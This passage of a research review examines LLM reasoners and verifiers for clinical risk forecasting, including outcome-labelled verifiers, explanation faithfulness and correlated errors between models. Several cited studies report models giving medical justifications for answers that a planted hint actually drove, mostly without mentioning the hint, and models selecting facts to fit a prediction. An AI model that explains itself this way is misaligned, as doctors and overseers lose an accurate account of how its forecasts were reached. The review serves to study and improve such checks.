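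Li and colleagues also tested whether the passages EviGen highlights contain the information needed to make the forecast. When the predictor saw only its five top-ranked passages, its AUC for death was 86.8 percent, almost the same as with everything it had retrieved. With five passages chosen by the expert-reviewed searches, the AUC fell to 66.1 percent. The highlighted passages also helped other models. Llama 3.1 8B, with no training on the task, scored 74.2 percent with EviGen's five passages and 59.6 percent with the five from the expert-reviewed searches.

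### Training the reasoner on outcomes

A hospital could also use its patients' outcomes to improve the reasoner, so that one model both predicts and explains. *ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical model that Chen and colleagues had trained using an answer key. The model wrote reasons and a prediction for each past patient, and the team kept the attempts whose prediction matched the outcome. When a prediction was wrong, they showed the model the true outcome as a hint, asked for several new explanations, and discarded any that mentioned the hint.

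The team then trains the model in two stages. The model first learns to reproduce the explanations the team kept. It then learns from pairs of explanations for the same patient to favor the one with the right prediction over the one with the wrong prediction.

Cao and colleagues tested the model on MIMIC-IV patients, using their diagnoses, procedures and medications. It was 90.5 percent accurate at predicting whether a patient would return to the hospital within 15 days, compared with 69.2 percent for the same base model fine-tuned on the outcomes alone. Accuracy rose from 88.9 to 97.7 percent for death during the next hospital visit, and from 39.9 to 55.6 percent for length of stay, which had four possible answers. On these figures, learning to write reasons made the forecasts much more accurate and did not require a second model.

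It is hard to believe, however, that the trained model correctly labeled 100.0 percent of the roughly 500 test patients who did not return. Before the second stage of training, it labeled 83.6 percent of them correctly. Readmission can depend on a fall or an infection after the patient goes home, so no forecast should be perfect for such a large group. The model also correctly labeled 100.0 percent of the patients who survived their next visit. Cao and colleagues don't comment on either result. Information about the outcome may have leaked into the records, but the paper has no evidence for or against this.

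### Are reasons worth more when they come from the forecaster?

Defenders of REVEAL can reply that it gives reasons for its predictions, which a direct classifier does not. Chaturvedi and colleagues present this as REVEAL's main advantage, and one of their cases shows why it could matter. The reasoner rated a 40-year-old woman as high risk, partly because of her asthma and cough. It also listed a slightly raised glucose level under "hypertriglyceridemia" (high levels of fat in the blood). An endocrinologist called that item inaccurate and judged that she was not yet at high risk, which agreed with the recorded outcome. The endocrinologist could not have checked the reasoning if the system had answered only "true".

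But REVEAL's explanations don't show how it reached its forecast. The reasoner is prompted to give its prediction before its explanation. A language model writes its words in order, so each of the ten explanations a doctor could read came too late to influence the prediction it supports. The verifier also affects the forecast, but it gives no reasons.

EviGen's explanations also come after the forecast, but attribution scores connect them to it by measuring each passage's effect on the predicted risk. The language model still supplies the medical argument, and its instructions require it to argue in the same direction as that effect. If the predictor has learned something medically irrelevant, the language model therefore has to justify it. Li and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and instructed the model to treat routine paperwork only as a sign of contact with the health system.

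Writing the reasons before the prediction doesn't guarantee that the two agree. Human readers checked 80 explanations from ReMedi and found that the reasoning supported the prediction in 92.5 percent of them. The figure was 60 percent for KARE, an earlier system that learned to write explanations and predict labels as separate tasks.

Reasoning before answering can also make predictions worse. Jang and colleagues found that language models tend to argue for one outcome and then become almost certain of it. When gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned before answering, its lowest confidence for any of 3,228 patients was 0.9998, which leaves almost no variation for ranking patients by risk. The team then fine-tuned a small model in three ways to predict deaths in intensive care. Training on answers alone gave an AUC of 86.4 percent. Adding reasons for only the true outcome lowered it to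 83.8 percent, even after averaging ten responses per patient. Training the model to argue for both survival and death before answering gave 86.9 percent, about the same as training on answers alone.

TRIAGE is the two-sided model after further training. Jang and colleagues tested whether its forecasts depend on the evidence it cites by erasing the measurements mentioned in its case for the outcome it had predicted, then running it again. The new forecasts no longer agreed with the old ones, whereas erasing the same number of measurements at random changed very little. The forecasts therefore depend on the cited measurements, but the written argument may still contribute nothing, because a classifier that gave no reasons would also change its forecast if it lost the most important measurements.

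Readers don't seem to prefer explanations from the more accurate model. Two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients. They gave GPT-5.1 the highest average, 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for TRIAGE, although TRIAGE's forecasts were more accurate. A list of the measurements that had influenced a separate predictor came last, at 3.07.

The seven medical students who reviewed EviGen's output also disliked bare evidence. They rated the predictor's passages and scores 2.71 on average, and 3.49 after a language model turned them into an explanation. An ordinary language model's explanation scored 3.34. The students had no access to the patients' records, so they had to assume that every prediction and quotation was correct.

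## Does a label taken from the outcome show that the reasoning was correct?

Chaturvedi and colleagues instruct REVEAL's verifier to judge whether "the analysis is correct or incorrect". The analysis contains both a prediction and the reasons for it, but the outcome label depends only on the prediction. A doctor who sees a high verifier score will probably take it as approval of the reasons too, so it matters whether a verifier trained this way learns to judge reasons at all.

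### Four explanations that an endocrinologist read

A senior endocrinologist rated the risk of a few test patients from their last two notes, then read REVEAL's explanations and rated the risk again. The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's mind. Chaturvedi and colleagues published four of these cases. The last column gives the outcome label that each analysis would receive:

| Patient | Reasoner | Endocrinologist | Record | Outcome label |
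|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a BMI of 33.4 | High risk | High risk | No diabetes | Incorrect |
| Black woman with high blood pressure and high cholesterol | High risk | High risk | Diabetes | Correct |
| Woman of 40 with asthma and a cough | High risk | Not yet high | No diabetes | Incorrect |
| Man with a BMI of 55.7 | Low risk | High risk | Diabetes | Incorrect |

Three of the four analyses get the same label but have little else in common. For the woman with the BMI of 33.4, the endocrinologist gave the same reasons as the reasoner. The one clear mistake in the explanation is the wrong obesity class. Correcting it would leave the label at "incorrect", and if she had developed diabetes, the label would have been "correct" despite the mistake.

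The explanation for the 40-year-old woman is much weaker. It listed her raised glucose under "hypertriglyceridemia". Her glucose was 106, only slightly above the normal range of 70 to 99. The reasoner also counted an instruction to stop taking pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, as a sign of diabetes risk. The endocrinologist agreed that her risk was rising but doubted that the decongestant mattered.

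For the man with the BMI of 55.7, the problem is how the reasoner weighed the evidence. Its output mentioned his severe obesity but gave more importance to his normal HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and to the fact that his BMI had not risen much. The endocrinologist thought that severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity should have counted for more.

The label "incorrect" therefore covers a reasonable argument, a careless one and one that misjudged the balance of the evidence. The single "correct" label went to an explanation that largely matches the endocrinologist's reasons, although it counts the patient's cholesterol twice, as a diagnosis and again through the drug that treats it. Four selected cases can't show how common each pattern is. Chaturvedi and colleagues also don't report the verifier's scores for these cases, so we can't tell whether it scored the first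 woman's explanation higher than the third patient's.

### How chance and late diagnoses distort the label

Suppose a patient's notes support a 30 percent risk of diabetes, and no reader could estimate the risk more accurately from them. A careful reasoner concludes that diabetes is unlikely, and a careless one concludes that it is likely. Over 100 such patients, the careful reasoning is labeled "correct" 70 times and the careless reasoning 30 times.

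*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the verifiers that developers use for reinforcement learning, provides a way to measure this loss. If a label should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps counts as a false positive. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of unsound arguments that the label approves, and $\rho^-$ the share of sound arguments that it rejects. The useful signal is then

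$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for one that approves sound and unsound arguments equally often. For the patients at 30 percent risk, $J$ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 45 percent risk it is only 0.1. REVEAL's verifier trains on patients whose five reasoning paths disagreed, so if the reasoner's doubts reflect real uncertainty, many of its training labels come from patients for whom $J$ is low.

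The calculation also assumes that careless reasoning leads to a different prediction. If both arguments lead to the prediction that diabetes is unlikely, each matches the label 70 percent of the time, and $J$ is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.

Chance errors like these average out over a large training set. *Checking the Checkers* contrasts them with systematic errors, which a model can learn. Late and missing diagnoses are systematic because they depend on how often a patient visits and how a hospital assigns codes. The team's corrections to the diagnosis dates seem to have worked well, since a manual check of 150 notes from 30 diabetic patients found only one remaining error.

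Chaturvedi and colleagues made no such correction for the patients without diabetes. They left out each patient's last recorded visit and treated it as evidence that the patient was still free of the disease. If someone came back once after two months and then moved away, "no diabetes" means only that two months passed without a diagnosis. A verifier trained on these labels may partly learn to predict who will receive a diabetes code at this hospital.

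### Why an ideal verifier could ignore the explanation

Perfect records would not solve the problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't make the following argument, but it follows from their design. Let $x$ be the notes and demographics, $p$ the prediction, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the eventual outcome. The reasoner writes $p$ and $e$ from $x$ alone, with some randomness in its choice of words. It has no other information about the patient, so for anyone who already has $x$, the explanation adds no information about $y$:

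$$P(y = p \mid x, p, e) = P(y = p \mid x).$$

The left side is the probability that the prediction comes true, which is what outcome labels train the verifier to estimate. The right side, where $p$ is simply the prediction under review, doesn't contain the explanation. If $r(x)$ is the patient's risk given the notes, the ideal verifier score is

$$s = \begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is "true"} \\ 1 - r(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is "false".} \end{cases}$$

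An ideal verifier trained on outcome labels is a risk predictor. The only part of the LLM's analysis it uses is the prediction, which determines whether it reports the patient's risk or the complement of that risk. This is still true if it is trained only on patients for whom the LLM gives mixed predictions, because those predictions also depend only on the LLM's input $x$. More patients and cleaner records would bring a real verifier closer to this ideal, which doesn't use the explanation.

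The equation requires the verifier to have all the information the reasoner had. If the reasoner received ten notes and the verifier only two, the explanation could give the verifier facts from the other eight. In REVEAL, both models receive the same two notes.

The explanations don't affect REVEAL's vote either. In the earlier example of a patient at 70 percent risk, only three of the ten paths predicted diabetes, but they had the highest scores and won the vote with $k$ at 3 or 5. The result would be the same if all ten explanations were nonsense, because the system is returning the verifier's own forecast, which the verifier could have made without a reasoner. With $k$ at 7, the vote went against that forecast, but the explanations still had no influence. The three paths also tie at 0.7, so the scores can't help the hospital choose which of their explanations to show a doctor.

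The same equation holds in mathematics, where the problem alone determines the right answer. But Cobbe and colleagues had a good reason to train a verifier that reads the solution. Solving a problem from scratch is hard for a small model, checking whether each line follows from the last is easier, and a valid derivation guarantees a right answer. A valid argument about diabetes gives no such guarantee, so checking it is much less useful to a verifier.

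### What a small verifier might still take from the explanation

Defenders of REVEAL can answer that its verifier is far from ideal, since a small model may miss facts in the notes that the explanation picks out. If $f(x)$ is what the small model actually extracts from the notes, the explanation can still be informative:

$$P(y = p \mid f(x), p, e) \neq P(y = p \mid f(x)).$$

On this view, the explanation is a summary of the notes. The reply is plausible, and training on outcome labels would teach the verifier to use explanations as summaries.

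However, using an explanation as a digest is different from judging its argument. Two explanations for the woman with the BMI of 33.4 could both mention her weight and her mother's diabetes, but one could correctly link obesity to insulin resistance while the other claims that obesity causes diabetes by weakening the bones. They contain the same facts about her and make the same prediction, so they are equally good digests and get the same outcome label.

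An invented finding could even raise the score. If the reasoner made up a high glucose result, a verifier that relied on the digest would increase its estimate of the patient's risk and give a prediction of diabetes a higher score. Training could teach the verifier to discount invented findings only if it could tell them from real ones. To do that, it would have to find the results in the notes, a task it needed the digest for.

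The direct classifier's higher AUC gives this defense little support so far. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the two systems were also trained on different patients and only REVEAL uses a vote.

### Explanations written to fit a prediction

Because REVEAL's reasoner states its prediction first, even a verifier that judged the argument would be judging something that played no part in the prediction. The probability of a whole reasoning path splits into two factors:

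$$P(p, e \mid x) = P(p \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, p).$$

In the example with ten paths, the same notes produce three arguments that the patient will develop diabetes and seven that the patient won't.

Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the reasoner's model, Llama 3.1 8B, a person's race, ethnicity or gender but no clinical facts, and its arguments changed from one answer to another. In one answer, it cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that diabetes is most common among non-Hispanic white people. In another, it wrote that the disease is more common among Black and Hispanic people, which matches the agency's data. It also gave contradictory answers about whether women or men have a lower risk. The model may have selected facts to fit each prediction, although a lack of knowledge could produce the same contradictions.

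Larger models also give reasons that don't match how they reached their answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. In one experiment, a hint named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Many of the explanations therefore gave medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. The position of the correct option in earlier examples, another possible hidden influence, had little effect.

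In a second experiment, for each step of a model's reasoning, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the matching part of the question and ran the model again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results with hints, because a model may use a fact and still reach the same answer without it if the remaining facts support that answer.

Putting the explanation before the prediction may not be enough to fix this. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 exam questions with a prompt that puts the reasoning before the answer. They removed from the question each clinical concept that a model had cited, and the answer changed for only 23.3 percent of the concepts. The share was 21.2 percent when the original answer was right and 39.8 percent when it was wrong. They call this a "correctness paradox",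 but low confidence could explain at least part of it, since answers given with low confidence change easily, whatever the researchers remove, and are wrong more often.

Bolla and colleagues ran every question ten times, and the six models gave their usual answer in 73 to 96 percent of runs on average. But the key factors a model listed in any two runs overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent (shared factors divided by all factors in either list). Some of the differences may be the same idea in different words. Still, if nine of REVEAL's ten paths vote for diabetes, they may agree only on the prediction and not on the reasons for it.

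*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studied models whose reward depended on the final answer, and found that this training didn't reliably make their reasoning support the answer. One check gave a second model the question and the reasoning to see whether it could work out the answer from them.

### How often bad reasoning gives the right answer

In mathematics and science, bad reasoning leads to right answers fairly often, which makes outcome labels more damaging. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected answers from a range of models to 2,500 university-level problems. Human experts found that 16.98 percent of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports the same pattern in solutions to olympiad problems.

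In medicine, the evidence is mostly individual cases. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one question where flawed reasoning led to the right answer and another where partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with checks on its final answers, acknowledges that those checks can accept a correct multiple-choice answer even when the argument for it is illogical or false. Models should reach the right answer by luck more often in a yes-or-no forecast than in either of these settings.

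The PRIME team also measured how well verifiers detect these lucky answers. They selected 2,530 responses that were hard to judge, and 18 experts labeled each one twice, once for the final answer and once for the answer and derivation together. The verifiers had the answer key. The table shows how often each one agreed with the experts:

| Verifier | Final answer | Answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
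| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to check answers | 88.7% | 73.3% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B, trained to check answers | 88.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% |

The two trained verifiers give a single verdict, and they lose about 14 or 15 points when that verdict has to cover the derivation as well as the answer. The general models, which were instructed to check the derivation and the answer separately, lose only two or three. Detecting a lucky answer is therefore possible, but building a verifier to check answers does not also give it this ability. REVEAL's verifier is also trained on outcomes and gives a single verdict, and it is much smaller than any of these four models.

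Two other studies examined how well models recognize faulty reasons. In mathematics, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that a model that scores solutions against a rubric detects flawed reasoning behind right answers more accurately than a step verifier or a yes-or-no check. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had each of ten models write a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason and then judge its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58, with GPT-4o at 1.00 and GPT-5 at −0.05. A low score may mean that the model failed to write a wrong reason, so these figures measure a model's agreement with itself, not its accuracy as a judge.

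### What happens when judges can't see the reasoning

The closest medical experiment to the one REVEAL needs comes from Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*. It concerns AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took correct runs, inserted one error into each copy, and had six LLM judges assess both versions. The main measure is how much more often a judge flags the faulty version:

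$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct run}).$$

A judge that flags everything gets a $\Delta$ of 0, the same as one that flags nothing. Ghafouri varied what the judges could see. In the last two rows, they had the same instructions to check each step:

| What the judges saw | $\Delta$, errors that left the answer unchanged | $\Delta$, errors that changed the answer |
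|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Also the agent's actions and the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the agent's actions and the record. Adding the reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered $\Delta$ by 0.18 for clinical values that the agent had misreported, perhaps because it made the false values seem more believable. This result is consistent with the argument that a judge with the full record gains little from an explanation, although these judges had no training on outcomes and the agents weren't making forecasts.

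The experiment also shows that checking only the result can miss a skipped step. In 38 of the faulty runs, Ghafouri had deleted a laboratory check that the agent should have made before placing an order. The order was unchanged, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs.

### Defining correct reasoning without the outcome

The usual remedy is to train on step labels, but someone must then decide what counts as an error. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) sorts errors in medical calculations into types, such as choosing the wrong formula or copying the wrong value from a note. The mistake about the BMI of 33.4 fits another type, in which a model reads a number correctly but misinterprets it, for instance by applying the wrong threshold. But an explanation can also fail by leaving something out, which leaves no faulty step to label.

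Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, approach this by listing what each diagnosis obliges a doctor to check. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung, for example, should look for imaging evidence and consider other causes of breathlessness. For each disease $y$, VeriDx has a profile with seven parts:

$$P_y = (C_y, S_y, A_y, M_y, Q_y, G_y, R_y).$$

These are, in order, the core features of the disease, findings that support it, findings against it, similar diseases to rule out, missing information to look for, essential tests, and conditions for settling on the diagnosis. An LLM extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed them. The verifier then marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated, using only the evidence available at that stage of the case.

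Missing information counts as unresolved, not as a negative finding. Applying this rule would have exposed an error in the analysis of the man with the BMI of 55.7. The notes didn't mention a family history of diabetes or high blood pressure, and the reasoner treated this omission as "the absence of other risk factors". That inference was unsafe whether or not he later developed diabetes.

Cao and Chen tested the system on 188 complex lung cases, revealing the evidence in three stages and letting GPT-5.5 revise its answers after each check. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

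| | No profiles | Profiles from an LLM | Profiles from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the diagnosis | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Planning tests | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The gain in planning tests is partly due to the design, because VeriDx adds missing tests from its profiles and the score rewards recommending required tests. The smaller gain in the final diagnosis is better evidence that the checks help. Profiles from an LLM did almost as well as those from specialists, which makes the method more affordable. However, an LLM also has to extract the claims and judge whether the reasoning meets each obligation, so it can misread the case. Cao and Chen have tested the system only on lung disease.

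A similar profile for diabetes could require the reasoner to check for a recent HbA1c result and steroid use. It would be less useful for deciding how far a BMI of 55.7 should outweigh a normal HbA1c, which the reasoner and the endocrinologist mainly disagreed about.

### Experiments that would settle the question for REVEAL

Chaturvedi and colleagues report no experiment in which they hid or swapped the explanations, so REVEAL's verifier may make little use of them. Zheng and colleagues swapped the patient's case instead, and their step verifier seemed to make little use of the patient's details.

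The simplest experiment is to train a second verifier on the same notes, predictions and labels, but without the explanations. It needs its own training, since the existing verifier might do badly without explanations only because it was trained with them. If the second verifier is as accurate on new patients, the explanations add nothing to the forecast. If the original is more accurate, a third verifier that receives only a list of the patient facts in each explanation would show how much of the advantage comes from having those facts picked out of the notes.

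Neither result would show whether a high score means good reasoning. To test this, researchers should compare pairs of explanations that make the same prediction for the same patient. The notes, prediction and outcome are identical within each pair, so only the explanations can make the scores differ. Physicians who don't know the outcome would choose the sounder explanation in each pair, and researchers would count how often the verifier scored that explanation higher.

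A verifier whose scores have nothing to do with the quality of the argument would agree with the physicians about 50 percent of the time. With $n$ pairs, each from a different patient, the standard error around that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

The MIMIC-IV test set has 291 patients, and every patient can supply a pair of paths that agree, because with only two possible predictions, at least two of any ten paths must make the same one. The standard error would be 2.9 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce a result outside the range from 44 to 56 percent. A result well above 56 percent would be the first direct evidence that REVEAL's verifier judges reasoning, but it would mean little unless the physicians also agreed with each other.

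Chaturvedi and colleagues have released their code and the information needed to rebuild their group of MIMIC-IV patients, so another team could run these experiments without access to the private hospital's notes.

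## Do verifiers catch the errors that reasoners make?

Even a verifier that ignored the argument would be useful if it stopped wrong predictions from reaching a doctor. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested their reasoner in three ways on the same patients, so comparing the results shows how many errors the verifier removes. In the first test, the reasoner gave one answer per patient, choosing the most probable word at every step. In the second, the answer came from a vote across ten reasoning paths (self-consistency). In the third, REVEAL's verifier scored ten paths, and only the highest-scoring ones counted in the vote.

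### REVEAL's errors, counted in patients

The test sets are small enough to recover patient counts from the published percentages. The private test set has 356 patients who developed diabetes and 356 who didn't, so a recall of 60.96 percent means 217 of 356. The MIMIC-IV test set has 147 patients who developed diabetes and 144 who didn't.

| Test set | Method | Diabetes cases found | False alarms | Patients labeled correctly |
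|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital (712) | Single answer | 192 | 142 | 406 |
| | Self-consistency | 179 | 139 | 396 |
| | REVEAL | 217 | 108 | 465 |
| MIMIC-IV (291) | Single answer | 40 | 25 | 159 |
| | Self-consistency | 18 | 9 | 153 |
| | REVEAL | 53 | 43 | 154 |

The verifier clearly helped at the private hospital. REVEAL labeled 59 more patients correctly than the single answer and 69 more than self-consistency, and it did better on patients who developed diabetes and on those who didn't. If the methods made their errors independently, the standard error of these differences would be about 18 patients, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

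Of the 291 MIMIC-IV patients, REVEAL labeled one more correctly than self-consistency and five fewer than the single answer. It found 53 diabetes cases, compared with 18 for self-consistency, but it also raised 34 more false alarms. REVEAL labeled 96 patients high-risk, and a random choice of 96 would have included about 48 who developed diabetes. Its higher recall therefore comes mostly from predicting diabetes more often.

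A shortage of training data doesn't explain the difference between the hospitals, because the MIMIC-IV verifier was trained on more paths (9,180) than the private hospital's verifier (5,550). The MIMIC-IV notes also have some predictive value, since the direct classifier, which has no reasoner, labeled 174 of those 291 patients correctly, 20 more than REVEAL.

These totals also don't show how often the verifier made things worse. REVEAL and self-consistency must have disagreed about at least 69 patients in each collection. The net gain from those disagreements was 69 correct labels at the private hospital and one on MIMIC-IV. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report how many of the majority answers that the verifier overturned were wrong and how many were right.

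AUC could show whether REVEAL ranks patients better or just predicts diabetes more often. REVEAL's AUC is almost the same as the single answer's, at 58.0 versus 57.7 percent on the private collection and 53.1 versus 53.7 percent on MIMIC-IV. But the comparison may be meaningless, because Chaturvedi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated REVEAL's AUC. If they used the reasoner's probability of answering "true", as they did for the other two methods, the figure leaves out the verifier's scores.

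### Why the validation accuracy is weak evidence

The verifier's own accuracy has been published only for the validation set, where it judged 84.9 percent of reasoning paths correctly for the private collection and 67.5 percent for MIMIC-IV. Before training, the same model scored 43.2 and 58.8 percent, so training added only about nine points on MIMIC-IV.

The verifier's 84.9 percent accuracy on the private data is too high to take at face value. Because the labels come from patient outcomes, judging whether a path is correct amounts to forecasting the outcome. The verifier's forecasts would then be right 84.9 percent of the time, while HiTGNN, the most accurate system on the private test set, labels 67.6 percent of patients correctly. The validation patients should also be harder than average, because the team kept only those whose five paths disagreed.

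One possible cause is overlap between training and validation patients. If the team drew individual paths for the validation set, the chance that none of the four other paths from the same patient were in the training set would be $0.05^4$, or about six in a million. Memorizing one of those paths is enough to reveal the answer.

Demographics may also contribute, since the team matched patients by age, race and gender in the private test set but not in the private training data. The direct classifier gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It has only one example per patient, so it can't benefit from companion paths, but its accuracy still fell from 70.5 percent on validation patients to 62.6 percent on test patients. A drop of 7.9 points leaves much of the verifier's 84.9 percent unexplained.

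Age can't explain the MIMIC-IV result, because the team matched the whole collection by age. The verifier judged 67.5 percent of validation paths correctly, but the full system labeled only 52.9 percent of test patients correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also covers patients whose paths all agree. The team doesn't report the verifier's accuracy per path on test patients separately for right and wrong predictions, so readers can't tell what share of the reasoner's errors it detects.

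### Errors on which every path agrees

REVEAL can't correct an error that all ten paths share, and its training data suggest that this limit affects a large share of patients. If each retained patient contributed five paths, all five agreed for 1,510 of the 2,620 training patients at the private hospital (58 percent) and 3,675 of the 5,511 in MIMIC-IV (67 percent).

REVEAL uses ten paths in practice, and ten agree less often than five. The two shares are closely related, though. Let $p$ be the chance that the reasoner predicts diabetes for a given patient on any one run. Five runs agree with probability $u_5 = p^5 + (1-p)^5$, and ten agree with probability

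$$u_{10} = p^{10} + (1-p)^{10} = u_5^2 - 2p^5(1-p)^5.$$

The last term is never more than 0.002. Because the average of a square is at least the square of the average, the share of all patients with ten matching paths must be at least the square of the share with five, minus 0.002. It also can't be higher than the share with five. If the test patients resemble the training patients, this gives the following ranges:

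| Test set | Share with ten matching paths | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Private hospital | 33–58% | 235–410 of 712 |
| MIMIC-IV | 44–67% | 129–194 of 291 |

A hospital could treat a low verifier score as a warning for patients whose five reasoning paths all agree, but these scores may be unreliable because the team excluded such patients from the verifier's training.

It would help to know how many of REVEAL's remaining errors are of this kind. On MIMIC-IV, the system still missed 94 of the 147 patients who developed diabetes. If all ten paths predicted "no diabetes" for most of those 94, a better verifier would not catch these cases without a change to the voting rule, and the hospital would do better to replace the reasoner. If most of the 94 had at least one path that predicted diabetes, the problem is that the verifier ranked that path too low.

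### Letting the verifier reject an answer

A verifier can respond to a unanimous error if the system lets it reject an answer without supplying another. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing rare diseases that works this way. A search program compares the patient's coded symptoms with a disease database and lists 30 candidates. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, then scores the candidates, and the system combines its scores with the search program's to pick a diagnosis.

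Ordinary code checks this diagnosis by listing features that nearly everyone with the disease has but the patient lacks, and any of the patient's findings that the disease doesn't explain. It also tests whether the biological pathways Gemma cited involve genes linked to the disease. In a separate call, Gemma reads the results and answers "confirm", "flag" or "refute". The verdict serves as a warning to the doctor but doesn't change the ranking.

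Chen reports how often each verdict occurred among 1,108 patients and how often the diagnosis was right. Those percentages give these approximate counts:

| Verdict | Patients | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 638 | 328 | 310 | 51.4% |
| Flag | 330 | 51 | 279 | 15.5% |
| Refute | 140 | 17 | 123 | 12.1% |
| Total | 1,108 | 396 | 712 | 35.7% |

Chen recommends treating both "flag" and "refute" as reasons to investigate further. Together they catch 402 of the 712 wrong diagnoses (56 percent) and raise false alarms on 68 of the 396 correct ones (17 percent). A hospital that acted only on "refute" would catch 17 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 4 percent of the correct diagnoses.

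The verifier is useful for flagging possible errors, but its approval is only weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. A "confirm" verdict raises the chance that the diagnosis is right from about 36 percent to about 51 percent.

The ability to reject matters because the search program left the right disease off the list for 340 patients, who account for nearly half of all the wrong diagnoses. Gemma can't pick a disease that isn't on the list. Similarly, there is no correct answer to choose for the diabetes patients whose ten paths all make the same mistake. REVEAL returns the mistaken answer, whereas CausalOdyssey can at least attach a warning.

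Gemma's judgment also seems to add something to the coded checks. Chen tried a fixed rule that used the same checks to give the three verdicts without a language model. Diagnoses that the rule confirmed were right 52.7 percent of the time, much like those Gemma confirmed, but 27.5 percent of the diagnoses the rule refuted were also right. Gemma's original score, used as a measure of confidence in the diagnosis, had an AUC of 72.6 percent for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Lowering that score after a "flag" or "refute" verdict raised the AUC to 78.0 percent.

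The results may still be too favorable, because the disease database draws on reports of some of the same patients. For 199 of the 370 patients in one of the four collections, the database entry for the correct disease cites the paper that described the patient. The correct diagnosis will match those patients unusually well, which makes it easier to confirm.

Chen also measured how much the results vary by chance. Removing the verifier, or either of two other components that run after the ranking, can't affect which disease comes first. But when Chen reran the system without them on 624 patients, accuracy changed by up to 2.4 percentage points because Gemma's sampled answers differed from run to run. On MIMIC-IV, the three methods that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested scored within 2.1 points of each other, on fewer than half as many patients.

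### Errors that the reasoner and the verifier share

In CausalOdyssey, the same model makes the diagnosis and judges it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls this self-verification, and distinguishes it from verification by a related model and by a model from a different family. REVEAL uses two related models, both from Meta's Llama 3 series. In either arrangement, whatever misled the reasoner may also mislead the verifier.

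*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also have more errors in common. The study measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure isn't useful for yes-or-no forecasts, because two wrong answers always match.

A hospital could count how often the reasoner and the verifier are both wrong about the same patient. Suppose the reasoner is wrong about 40 percent of patients, and so is the forecast implied by the verifier's verdicts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 16 percent of patients, and the verifier will catch 60 percent of the reasoner's errors. If both are wrong about 30 percent of patients, the verifier will catch 25 percent of the reasoner's errors, even though each model's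 accuracy is the same as before.

The most direct medical evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026). The researchers had each model judge its own and other models' answers to questions about medical images, without telling it which model had written them. They analyzed only wrong answers, and adjusted for how readily each verifier approves answers and how convincing each model's errors are. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. The cause could be a shared gap in knowledge or merely a familiar style.

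REVEAL's training may reduce this problem, because the verifier learns from outcome labels where the reasoner goes wrong. But the labels help only for patients whose reasoning paths reach different conclusions. When the reasoner makes the same mistake on every path, the verifier can rely only on what it learned before this training, and much of that probably resembles what the reasoner learned.

A verifier from a different developer can still make the same errors as the reasoner. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that models from different families share fewer errors on average than models from the same family, but among models of similar size, the results for same-family and different-family pairs overlap substantially. A hospital would have to measure how often its own reasoner and verifier make the same errors.

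*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem outside medicine. It compares LLM judges with models built to give verdicts, and finds that the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized model, even when set to reason at length. Two judges from different companies may therefore approve the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make the answer look safer than it is.

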